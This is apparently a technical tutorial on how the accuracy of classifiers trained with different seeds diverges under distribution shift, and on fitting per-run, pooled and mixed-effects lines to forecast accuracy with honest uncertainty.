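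Even when the points lie on a line, the average can hide groups of cases that behave differently. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the positive correlation is often an artifact of pooling dissimilar OOD examples. A forecast from the line therefore applies to the OOD test set as a whole, and anyone who depends on one part of it needs a separate line for that part.

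## How much do training runs that differ only in random seed diverge under shift?

Training runs that differ only in random seed usually have almost the same ID accuracy. On shifted data, their accuracy can differ by a fraction of a percentage point to more than 60 points, depending on the shift. A line fitted across classifiers cannot forecast these differences, because it gives the same OOD forecast to all runs with the same ID accuracy.

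### Underspecification and structural failure

Predictors with the same held-out accuracy can use different features. The classifier in the worked example had an accuracy of 0.91 at μ = 0.9 and 0.59 at μ = 0.1. A classifier that ignored the cue and was right on 91% of both matching and conflicting cases would have the same held-out accuracy, but it would still score 0.91 at μ = 0.1. When training is underspecified, it may produce either classifier, depending on a chance element such as the order of the data.

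D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, in which the misleading feature improves ID accuracy, so every well-trained run uses it, whatever its seed. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that the image does not contain, in which case the most accurate ID predictor would have to use the marks. Colored MNIST has the same problem, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit's shape does.

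Their simplest example of underspecification is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day, but at the peak, 1.5% of the population is infected in the first case and 30% in the second. In their simulation, the starting guess for D determined which forecast the fitting procedure returned.

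In a mixture family, the lines of runs with equal ID accuracy cross at the training value μ₀ and fan out from there. If run i has slope b_i, then

$$a_i(\mu) = a_0 + b_i(\mu-\mu_0), \qquad \mathrm{SD}[a(\mu)] = |\mu-\mu_0|\;\mathrm{SD}[b]$$

where SD is the standard deviation across runs. With μ₀ = 0.9 and slopes that have a standard deviation of 0.05, the accuracies have a standard deviation of 0 at μ = 0.9, 0.02 at μ = 0.5 and 0.04 at μ = 0.1.

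### Image classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times with different seeds and three ways of setting the initial weights. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest severity.

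| Test data | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread between ResNet-50 runs is more than 20 times as large under pixelation as on ordinary images, but only about three times as large under changed brightness. BiT's runs differ less than ResNet-50's under pixelation but more under changed contrast, so large-scale pretraining does not reduce the spread for every shift.

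The spread is also small compared with the drop in accuracy that all the runs share. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, while two of its runs would typically differ by about 3 points, so choosing a better seed would recover very little of the lost accuracy.

ID accuracy did little to predict which runs were more accurate under shift. The 95% intervals for the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on each corruption all included zero, as did those for the correlation between accuracies on any two corruptions. ObjectNet accuracy had a moderate rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy for BiT (0.47), but the correlation for ResNet-50 (0.22) could have been due to chance.

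Runs with similar accuracy can disagree about individual images. On average, two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 51% of ObjectNet images and about 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

### Medical images

The medical experiments used far fewer runs and smaller test sets. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. AUROC varied more between runs on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Some extra variation was likely because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set, but the difference was still statistically significant after accounting for sample size (p = 0.007). Two of the runs also had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on every familiar camera type but clearly differed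 on the new one.

The evidence from a classifier of skin conditions is weaker. Across ten runs, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation small groups would produce by chance. Only the result for type IV, with 798 images, stood out (p = 0.03). But they tested four skin types, and this result could easily be a coincidence. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time.

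### Language models

The largest differences between seeds come from a test of sentence understanding. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. ID accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

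They then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swapped pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, where guessing would give 50%. The runs were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, so a tester who examined only those would have found little sign of underspecification.

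D'Amour and colleagues extended this experiment to pretraining. They pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. ID accuracy for the 100 resulting classifiers ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%, and its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was only 0.07. The highest correlation with any stress test was 0.43, for misspelled sentences.

Most of the stress tests were also only weakly correlated with each other. HANS accuracy had rank correlations between about −0.1 and 0.2 with all the others, while two versions of the spelling test had a correlation of 0.8. A run that does well under one shift may do badly under another, so testers have to measure the spread across seeds separately for each sweep.

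Seeds also affected how strongly the models relied on gender stereotypes. In one task, BERT scored how similar two sentences were, such as one about a woman walking and one about a doctor walking. The experimenters measured how strongly each run associated each job with women, then correlated this with the actual share of women in that job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 between runs, although all the runs scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. In another task, which tested what a pronoun refers to, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a similarly wide range, 0.31 to 0.55, across different types of model.

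Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint tended to resemble each other, especially on the pronoun task. Someone who downloads one pretrained model and fine-tunes it 20 times will therefore miss the variation that comes from pretraining.

### How much of the spread is measurement noise?

Even on ordinary data, accuracy varies between seeds, but little of this variation reflects real differences in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the test set in half and found that the runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

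The reason is that the runs make nearly independent errors, so a mistake on one image says almost nothing about whether the same run will get another image wrong. Let p_i be the share of runs that classify image i correctly, and n the number of images. With independent errors, the variance of test accuracy across runs would be the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) divided by n². For CIFAR-10 this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost the whole of the measured 0.149. Subtracting this noise gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the whole distribution:

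$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}[\text{test accuracy}] - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\right)$$

The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is 0.033 points, so real differences between runs account for about 5% of the measured variance. This holds for stable training that has run to completion. After four passes through the data, the measured standard deviation was 0.56 points and the true one 0.52. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Large on a small dataset of paraphrases, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points.

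Under shift, the real differences grow. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and applied the same correction to five test sets.

| Test set | SD of true accuracy across runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic and other renditions | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, sketches | 0.257 |

Even for sketches, the best and worst of 50 runs would typically differ by only a little over one point. Again, a run's performance on one shifted set barely predicted its performance on another. The highest R² was 0.14, between the two sets with many sketch-like images, and R² was below 0.01 for every other pair.

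These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues, who found that differences on ImageNet were consistent with randomly distributed errors (p = 0.203) but those on ObjectNet were not (p = 0.002). Noise cannot explain their pixelation result either. With 50,000 images and a mean accuracy of 19.7%, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but they measured 2.4.

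Jordan does not know why shift increases the variation, but cites a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues about classifiers trained without pretraining. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, training leaves the weights for that direction near their random starting values. These weights don't affect how in-distribution (ID) inputs compare with one another, but they matter once a shift moves inputs in that direction. This would explain why ImageNetV2, which was built to resemble the original data, shows little variation.

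However, different starting weights cannot be the only cause. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recogniser from identical weights with six seeds. The share of words it got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from other speakers. The run with the fewest errors on the familiar recordings had the most on Common Voice.

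They also tested for measurement noise. For each run, they divided the error rate for the worst-served accent group by the rate for the best-served group. Expanding the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings reduced the sampling uncertainty for a single run by a factor of nine, but the ratio's standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. Adding more varied speech, which more than doubled the training data, reduced the seed effect on most measures but did not remove it.

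### Shifts with little extra variation

Variation does not always increase under shift. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts such as new hospitals and new camera locations, reports that variation was not significantly higher OOD than ID on most of its datasets. The standard deviation averaged 2.6 points OOD and 2.0 ID, excluding two datasets, on product reviews and online comments, where the OOD measure covers a smaller group of cases and is naturally more variable. *WILDS* suggests this may be because the benchmark provides training data from several sources and a separate OOD set for choosing between models. Both could rule out some predictors that an ordinary training set would not.

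There is at least one large exception to the average. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes the accuracy of ten DenseNet-121 runs as varying wildly on the benchmark's tissue slides from new hospitals.

### Spread at different sizes of shift

The most useful seed experiments for forecasting from a sweep measure the same runs at several sizes of shift. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They then used software to try to prove, for each of 100 test images, that no change of up to ε in each pixel can alter a network's answer. A network's certified robustness is the share of those images for which the proof succeeds. It measures resistance to the worst possible change rather than accuracy on a shifted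 distribution, but ε measures the size of the change, much like a shift parameter.

| Images | ε | Mean certified (%) | SD across runs (points) | Correlation between halves of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
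| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. On MNIST, the spread in certified robustness was largest at the middle value of ε, as one would expect if every run's curve falls steeply but at a slightly different ε. Mean certified robustness fell by about 30 points for each 0.001 of ε, so shifting a run's curve by 0.001 along the ε axis would be enough to produce a difference as large as the standard deviation of certified robustness.

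The last column helps separate real differences from noise. If r is the correlation between halves, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the share of the variance on the full test set that reflects lasting differences between runs. The estimate is 99% for MNIST at ε = 0.007 and 47% for the Mars images at ε = 0.0006. With only ten runs, the second figure is very rough, but noise may well account for about half of the variance there.

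Probe scores varied more across seeds as the shift grew in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small predictors that read a language model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer is correct. They used five seeds and tested the probes on science questions, with a score of 1 for a perfect ranking of the answers by reliability and 0 for a random one. For probes that read the model's top layer, the standard deviation of the score across seeds was 0.03 after training on the same dataset, 0.12 after training on a mixture of other datasets, and 0.18 after training only on other kinds of task. For the middle layer, the standard deviations were 0.03, 0.07 and 0.10.

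This study varied the training data and kept the test questions the same, so it is not a sweep of fixed predictors, but it does show that a single seed can be misleading. At the largest shift, the single top-layer probe in the main experiment scored −0.33, much worse than random, while the average over five seeds was −0.02. Averaging each seed's middle-layer scores over three datasets halved the standard deviation across seeds at that shift, from 0.10 to 0.05, so seeds can differ more on each dataset than their averages do.

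### Runs that split into two groups

Under shift, most seeds may score alike while one or two do much worse. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image networks to decide whether two objects in a picture were the same. In one set-up, they trained a CLIP vision transformer on pairs of squiggles and tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Four of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy on these new kinds of object, while the fifth did substantially worse on all three. With another CLIP network, trained on handwritten characters, two of five runs fell well below the rest. The runs had the same starting weights and differed only in the order of the data.

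Five runs are too few to estimate how often training fails, but work on BERT gives a reason to expect runs to fall into separate groups. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured the loss along a straight line between the weights of pairs of fine-tuned text classifiers. The loss stayed low within some clusters of classifiers but rose sharply between clusters. The clusters also used different strategies on diagnostic tests. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping the 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues by their accuracy on word-overlap sentences gives essentially the same groups as dividing them by these rises in loss.

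The average accuracy across runs can then be far from the accuracy of any single run. Suppose half the runs in the worked example produce classifiers that rely on the cue, with a slope of 0.40, and half produce classifiers that don't, with a slope of 0. The average line gives an accuracy of 0.75 at μ = 0.1, but each classifier's accuracy there is either 0.59 or 0.91.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents trained to operate a computer. In the hardest setting, about 40% of runs scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, although with ten runs the evidence for two groups was only suggestive (p = 0.07). The experimenters also trained agents on every combination of eight seeds and three independent draws of training data. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the data draw and from unexplained differences between runs.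 Changing only the seed can therefore understate how much a newly trained model might differ.

### What to measure before fitting a line

Before fitting a line across runs, a tester needs to estimate the spread at each value of the shift parameter, because the spread on ID data may be far smaller than the spread under shift. This takes more than a handful of runs. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation estimated from five runs has a typical error of about 35%, which falls to 24% with ten runs and 10% with 50.

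The tester also has to plot the individual runs, since a mean and standard deviation don't show whether the runs fall into two groups. Even then, the tester will miss a group if none of the trained runs belong to it. If 20% of runs fail badly under shift, a set of five runs will include no failure 33% of the time, and a set of ten 11% of the time. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Finally, the tester has to subtract measurement noise, which can be large at the far end of a sweep. In the earlier example, only 100 of the 1,000 held-out cases were conflicting. At an average accuracy of 0.55 on those cases, independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points between equally good runs. Jordan's formula can estimate this noise if the tester has saved whether each run was right on each case. The formula does not measure the error that all the runs share when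 the 100 cases happen to be unusually hard or easy. The tester can reduce that error by testing on more cases, but not by training more runs.

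## How is a linear relation fitted across seeds, and how uncertain is the forecast?

A tester who has measured several training runs at a range of shift values can fit one line to all the results, a separate line to each run, or a mixed-effects model, which gives each run its own line but estimates all the lines together. The forecast's uncertainty depends mostly on which run is being forecast and how far the forecast extends beyond the tested values.

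### A line for every run

If run s has an exactly linear response to the shift, its measured accuracy at θ is

$$y_s(\theta) = a_s + b_s\,\theta + e_s(\theta)$$

where a_s is the run's accuracy at θ = 0, b_s is its slope, and e_s is test noise, which arises because the test set is finite. With n independent test cases and a true accuracy of p, the noise has variance p(1 − p)/n. Statisticians call this a random-coefficient model because they treat each pair (a_s, b_s) as a random draw from the population of runs that the same training procedure could produce. That population has a mean intercept α, a mean slope β, variances σ_a² and σ_b², and a covariance σ_ab.

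*Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (Bates, Mächler and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the model with 18 people who slept three hours a night while researchers measured their reaction times on ten days. The average reaction time started at 251 milliseconds and rose by 10.5 milliseconds a day, but the slope varied between people, with a standard deviation of 5.9 milliseconds a day. In a sweep, training runs replace people and the shift parameter replaces days.

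Suppose three seeds produce classifiers that all score 0.91 at the training value μ = 0.9 but have different accuracies on conflicting cases. Seed B produces the classifier from the earlier worked example.

| Seed | Conflicting cases | Matching cases | Slope | μ = 0.9 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.961 | 0.511 | 0.91 | 0.706 | 0.501 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.950 | 0.400 | 0.91 | 0.750 | 0.590 |
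| C | 0.65 | 0.939 | 0.289 | 0.91 | 0.794 | 0.679 |

One stress test at μ = 0.5 can rank these classifiers, which ID accuracy cannot do however large the held-out set. With 1,000 separate test cases for each seed, the 4.4-point difference between neighbouring seeds has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test would misorder any given pair of neighbours only about 1% of the time. The order found at μ = 0.5 then holds at every μ below 0.9, because straight lines that meet at 0.9 cannot cross again.

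### Pooled, separate and mixed fits

A pooled regression fits one line to all nine accuracies in the last three columns, regardless of seed. That line, 0.55 + 0.40μ, is the correct average, but its forecast at μ = 0.1 is 0.59 for every seed, which is 9 points too high for A and 9 points too low for C.

Separate regressions avoid this error, and without test noise they would recover each line exactly. With noise, some of the apparent differences between slopes are accidental. A mixed-effects model corrects for this by moving each estimated slope towards the average. If b̂_s is a seed's own estimate and τ² is its noise variance, the corrected slope is roughly

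$$\tilde b_s = \beta + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\tau^2}\,(\hat b_s-\beta)$$

The three slopes above have a standard deviation of 0.111. If the tester uses 1,000 cases at μ = 0.9 and 1,000 at μ = 0.5, τ is about 0.041 and the fraction is 0.88, so an estimated slope of 0.511 becomes 0.498. With 100 cases at each value, the fraction is 0.42 and the same estimate becomes 0.447. The full model also adjusts the intercepts and must estimate β and the variances.

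The model also has to let intercepts and slopes correlate. In the example, the three seeds have accuracies of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 at μ = 0 but the same accuracy at μ = 0.9, so the correlation between intercepts and slopes is −1. Software users often set this correlation to zero to simplify the fit, which here would imply a standard deviation of 14 points between seeds at μ = 0.9. Bates and colleagues warn that the predictions of a model without the correlation depend on where the scale has its zero. They would ideally use such a model only on scales with a meaningful zero.

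A better simplification for this example is to measure the shift from the training value, as μ − 0.9, and give all seeds the same intercept, so that only the slopes vary. This suits any procedure whose runs have nearly equal ID accuracy.

Another common default is to fit the log-odds of a correct answer, but this turns a linear relation between accuracy and μ into a curved one. For seed B, the log-odds are 2.31 at μ = 0.9 and 1.10 at μ = 0.5. Extending a straight line through these two points to μ = 0.1 gives an accuracy of 0.47, while the true value is 0.59. For a mixture family, the tester should fit accuracy directly and give less weight to the noisier points.

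### How many seeds a mixed model needs

The full model has six unknowns, which *Derivative Computations and Robust Standard Errors for Linear Mixed Effects Models* (2016) lists for the sleep data: the average intercept, the average slope, the variances of the intercept and slope, their covariance, and the noise variance. Three seeds provide only three intercepts and three slopes for estimating the intercept and slope variances and their covariance.

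*Fixed or random?* (Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler, 2022) simulated this problem with plants on two to eight mountains, where temperature affected plant height differently on each mountain. With few mountains, estimates of the variance between them were biased and imprecise. The estimates became reasonably stable from about five mountains, and the paper advises planning for at least eight. In similar simulations in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, having fewer than five groups did not necessarily bias the estimate of the average slope but could bias the estimate of the variance. Three seeds may therefore give a fair estimate of the average line but a poor estimate of how much a new run would differ from it.

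With so few seeds, a tester can estimate a separate coefficient for each one and make no claim about the population. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability* (2026) does this for language models whose stored facts were edited one after another, in an order set by the seed. For one model and editing method, the measured harm was 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 with three different orders, and the paper reports them separately rather than averaging them.

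Oberpriller and colleagues recommend starting with a mixed model regardless of the number of groups. If the software warns of a singular fit, meaning an estimated variance of zero or an estimated correlation of −1 or 1, they recommend first dropping the correlation and then switching to separate coefficients. Dropping the correlation is bad advice for a sweep like the one above, where the true correlation is −1. Measuring the shift from the training value and removing the variation in intercepts would solve the problem without distorting the fit.

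### Resampling whole runs

Accuracies from one seed are not independent, since a seed with a steep slope is below the average line at every shifted value. A pooled regression nevertheless treats each accuracy as independent evidence. For the nine accuracies in the example, its 95% interval for the average slope is 0.27 to 0.53. If the tester measures the same three seeds at nine values of μ instead of three, without training another classifier, the interval shrinks to 0.33 to 0.47.

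The correct calculation uses one slope per seed. Three slopes with a standard deviation of 0.111 give a standard error of 0.064. With so few values, the interval extends 4.30 standard errors on either side of the mean instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from 0.12 to 0.68. Measuring at more values of μ doesn't narrow the interval.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls the mistake pseudoreplication, which means counting dependent observations as if they were independent. Oberpriller and colleagues simulated datasets in which temperature had no average effect but its effect differed between mountains. A regression that ignored the mountains reported a significant effect in about 20% of datasets when the differences were small and 80% when they were large, compared with 5% for a valid test.

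A bootstrap can account for the grouping by resampling whole seeds. The tester draws seeds at random with replacement, keeps all the accuracies from each drawn seed, refits the line, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting slopes. Drawing individual accuracies instead would treat those from the same seed as independent, which is the same error the pooled regression makes.

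Even the correct bootstrap works badly with three seeds. One draw in 27 contains only seed A and one in 27 contains only seed C, so the interval for the average slope is the full range of the three seeds' slopes, from 0.29 to 0.51. The interval based on Student's t distribution is much wider, from 0.12 to 0.68. Krishnamachari recommends t intervals for fewer than about eight units if the values are roughly normal. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) likewise cautions that narrow bootstrap intervals from its five datasets reflect how similar the datasets are, not a large sample.

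### Seeds and test cases together

Resampling only the seeds leaves out the error they share from being tested on the same examples. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times and devised the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for variation from both seeds and test examples. Each round samples seeds and test examples separately, then scores every sampled seed on the sampled examples.

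They used it to compare two ways of weakening gender stereotypes: pretraining BERT from scratch on text with swapped pronouns, or training an already pretrained BERT further on such text. Pretraining from scratch seemed better, with a correlation between the model's associations and real occupational statistics of 0.19 instead of 0.26. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the 60 occupations in the test, and 0.132 when they resampled both. The evidence was therefore strong only if those 60 occupations were treated as the only ones of interest.

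Leaving out the variation between seeds is just as serious. In one comparison on household records in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), the improvement was 0.0037. Averaging the five seeds first and resampling only the households gave an interval of 0.0004 to 0.0075. Resampling the seeds as well widened the interval to between −0.0031 and 0.0128, which includes zero, so the paper reports no effect.

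*Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (2026) uses only three seeds and eight shared tasks. It reports a crossed bootstrap interval but relies mainly on whether the effect has the same sign in every seed. That is also weak evidence, because if there were no real effect, all three seeds would still agree in sign a quarter of the time.

Seeds do not always matter this much. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), differences between the 20 seeds explain only 2.9% of the variance left after accounting for classifier and type of shift. However, that analysis gave each seed its own intercept but not its own slope, so a seed difference that grows with the shift, as in the three-seed example, would be partly counted as residual variance.

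### The average run, a new run and the deployed run

A forecast can be for the average of all possible runs, a future run, or one trained classifier that a company is about to deploy. The estimate may be the same for all three, but the uncertainty differs greatly among them.

For the average run, the forecast at θ is α + βθ, and the error comes from having sampled only a few seeds. A forecast for a new run also has to allow for that run's own deviation from the average, whose variance is

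$$\sigma_a^2 + 2\theta\sigma_{ab} + \theta^2\sigma_b^2$$

For the deployed classifier, the tester can use the line measured on that classifier. Differences between seeds then matter only when the tester moves a noisy slope towards the average across seeds. The table gives forecasts at μ = 0.1. The rows for the average and for a new run leave out test noise. The 20 seeds have the same average and spread as the original three. The last row extends seed B's line from tests with 1,000 cases each at μ = 0.9 and μ = 0.5.

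| Forecast for | Seeds | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average run | 3 | 0.59 | 0.37 to 0.81 |
| The average run | 20 | 0.59 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| A new run | 3 | 0.59 | 0.15 to 1.00 |
| A new run | 20 | 0.59 | 0.40 to 0.78 |
| Seed B itself | 1 | 0.59 | 0.53 to 0.65 |

Training more seeds can make the forecast for the average run as precise as the tester likes, but the interval for a new run can't become much narrower than 0.42 to 0.76, because runs differ that much. The intervals assume that slopes are normally distributed, so they would be misleading if the runs split into two groups.

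These differences affect how a tester should choose between statistical models. *Conditional Model Selection in Mixed-Effects Models with cAIC4* (2018) describes a criterion for picking the model that best predicts future observations from groups already in the data. That criterion suits forecasts for a classifier that has already been trained and tested. A company that retrains its classifier every month needs a forecast for a new run, which the old classifier's line may predict poorly.

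If a company trains a classifier with several seeds and deploys the one that scores best on a stress test, that model's measured accuracy will tend to be too high, because its score was probably due partly to luck. Moving the estimate towards the average across seeds reduces this bias, and testing the model again on fresh cases removes it.

More test cases and more seeds reduce different errors. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained game-playing agents with 30 seeds and divided the variance in their scores into four parts: lasting differences between seeds, differences in difficulty between maps, maps that suit some seeds better than others, and chance in a single evaluation. In a classifier sweep, test cases take the place of maps. Only more seeds, not more cases, can reduce the error that lasting differences between seeds cause in the estimate for an average run.

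### Predicting one stress test from another

Instead of following each run along the sweep, a tester can plot the runs' accuracies at one value, θ₂, against their accuracies at another, θ₁. The slope k of a regression through these points is the covariance of the two accuracies divided by the variance at θ₁. Without test noise, the random-coefficient model gives

$$k = \frac{\sigma_a^2 + (\theta_1+\theta_2)\,\sigma_{ab} + \theta_1\theta_2\,\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_a^2 + 2\theta_1\sigma_{ab} + \theta_1^2\sigma_b^2}$$

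If the runs differ only in their intercepts, k is 1. If they all have the same accuracy at the training value μ₀, then a_s = constant − μ₀b_s, and the expression simplifies to

$$k = \frac{\theta_2-\mu_0}{\theta_1-\mu_0}$$

For the three seeds, a linear fit predicting accuracy at μ = 0.1 from accuracy at μ = 0.5 has slope k = (−0.8)/(−0.4) = 2. Each point of difference between seeds at μ = 0.5 therefore corresponds to two points at μ = 0.1. This slope describes differences between runs, so it is not comparable to the slopes of 0.29 to 0.51 along the sweep.

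With θ₁ = 0.9, the formula becomes zero divided by zero because the predictor, ID accuracy, does not vary. In practice it varies slightly between runs. Suppose the true ID accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, unrelated to the slopes along the sweep. Then k is 1, so a run that is 0.2 points better at μ = 0.9 is on average 0.2 points better at μ = 0.1. But the runs differ by about 9 points at μ = 0.1, so ID accuracy explains only about 0.05% of the variance there. The correlation between ID and shifted accuracy can therefore be close to zero even when every run follows a perfect line.

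### How test noise flattens the slope

Test noise in the accuracy at θ₂ scatters the points without changing the average slope. Noise in the accuracy at θ₁, the predictor, makes the slope too small. It spreads the points horizontally, and the extra spread has nothing to do with accuracy at θ₂. If V₁ is the true variance between runs at θ₁ and v₁ is the noise variance, the expected slope in a large sample of runs is

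$$k_{\text{observed}} = k\,\frac{V_1}{V_1+v_1}$$

In the example, the true standard deviation at μ = 0.5 is 4.4 points. If each run has its own 1,000 test cases, the fraction is 0.91 and the slope falls from 2 to 1.83. With 100 cases each, the fraction is 0.51 and the slope is 1.03, so a tester might conclude that differences between runs barely grow as the shift increases.

*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) measures reliability with a similar fraction, the variance of interest divided by the total variance, and estimates the variance components with mixed-effects models. In the paper's example the variance of interest is between test sentences, whereas here it is between training runs.

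Dividing the observed slope by this fraction recovers k, which is the right slope for forecasting a run tested on a very large set. The flattened slope is better for a new run tested on only 100 cases, because that run's measured accuracy contains the same amount of noise. If the tester knew that seed A's true accuracy at μ = 0.5 was 0.706, using the flattened slope of 1.03 would give a forecast of 0.544 at μ = 0.1, while the true value is 0.501.

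The correction needs an estimate of v₁. When all runs share one test set, p(1 − p)/n is usually too large, because part of that variance comes from the choice of test images, which affects every run alike. For a two-class problem, Jordan proves that the variance between runs caused by noise is about the error rate divided by 2n, if the runs are jointly calibrated. This means, for example, that among images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% are cats. A misleading cue can easily break this condition, so under shift it is safer to estimate the noise from saved records of which images each run classified correctly.

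The formula for the flattened slope also requires separate test cases at θ₁ and θ₂. If both tests use the same conflicting cases, a run that was lucky on those cases will look good at both values, and this shared noise can make the slope too steep instead of too flat.

In a single run's sweep, the predictor is the shift parameter, which has no measurement noise because the tester sets it when building the test sets. Noise in the measured accuracies therefore makes the fitted slope uncertain but does not bias it towards zero.

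### How extrapolation multiplies error

A line through measurements y₁ at θ₁ and y₂ at θ₂ gives, at a third value θ*,

$$\hat y(\theta^*) = \frac{\theta_2-\theta^*}{\theta_2-\theta_1}\,y_1 + \frac{\theta^*-\theta_1}{\theta_2-\theta_1}\,y_2$$

For a value between the two measurements, both weights lie between 0 and 1, so the forecast averages the errors. Outside that range one weight is negative and the other is above 1. Forecasting μ = 0.1 from μ = 0.9 and μ = 0.7 requires weights of −3 and 4. Seed B scores 0.91 and 0.83 at these values, and the forecast is

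$$-3 \times 0.91 + 4 \times 0.83 = 0.59$$

The estimate is right, but the weights multiply the test noise as well. With 1,000 independent cases at each value, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{9 \times \frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{1000} + 16 \times \frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{1000}} \approx 0.055$$

or 5.5 percentage points, although the two measured accuracies have standard errors of only 0.9 and 1.2 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.48 to 0.70. That covers much of the difference between seeds A and C.

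The tester can do much better with the same number of cases. Each row of this table uses 2,000 cases in total.

| Evidence on seed B | Standard error at μ = 0.1 (points) |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy at μ = 0.9 and μ = 0.7 | 5.5 |
| Overall accuracy at μ = 0.9 and μ = 0.5 | 2.9 |
| The cases from the first row, with matching and conflicting cases scored separately | 2.2 |
| 1,000 matching and 1,000 conflicting cases | 1.4 |

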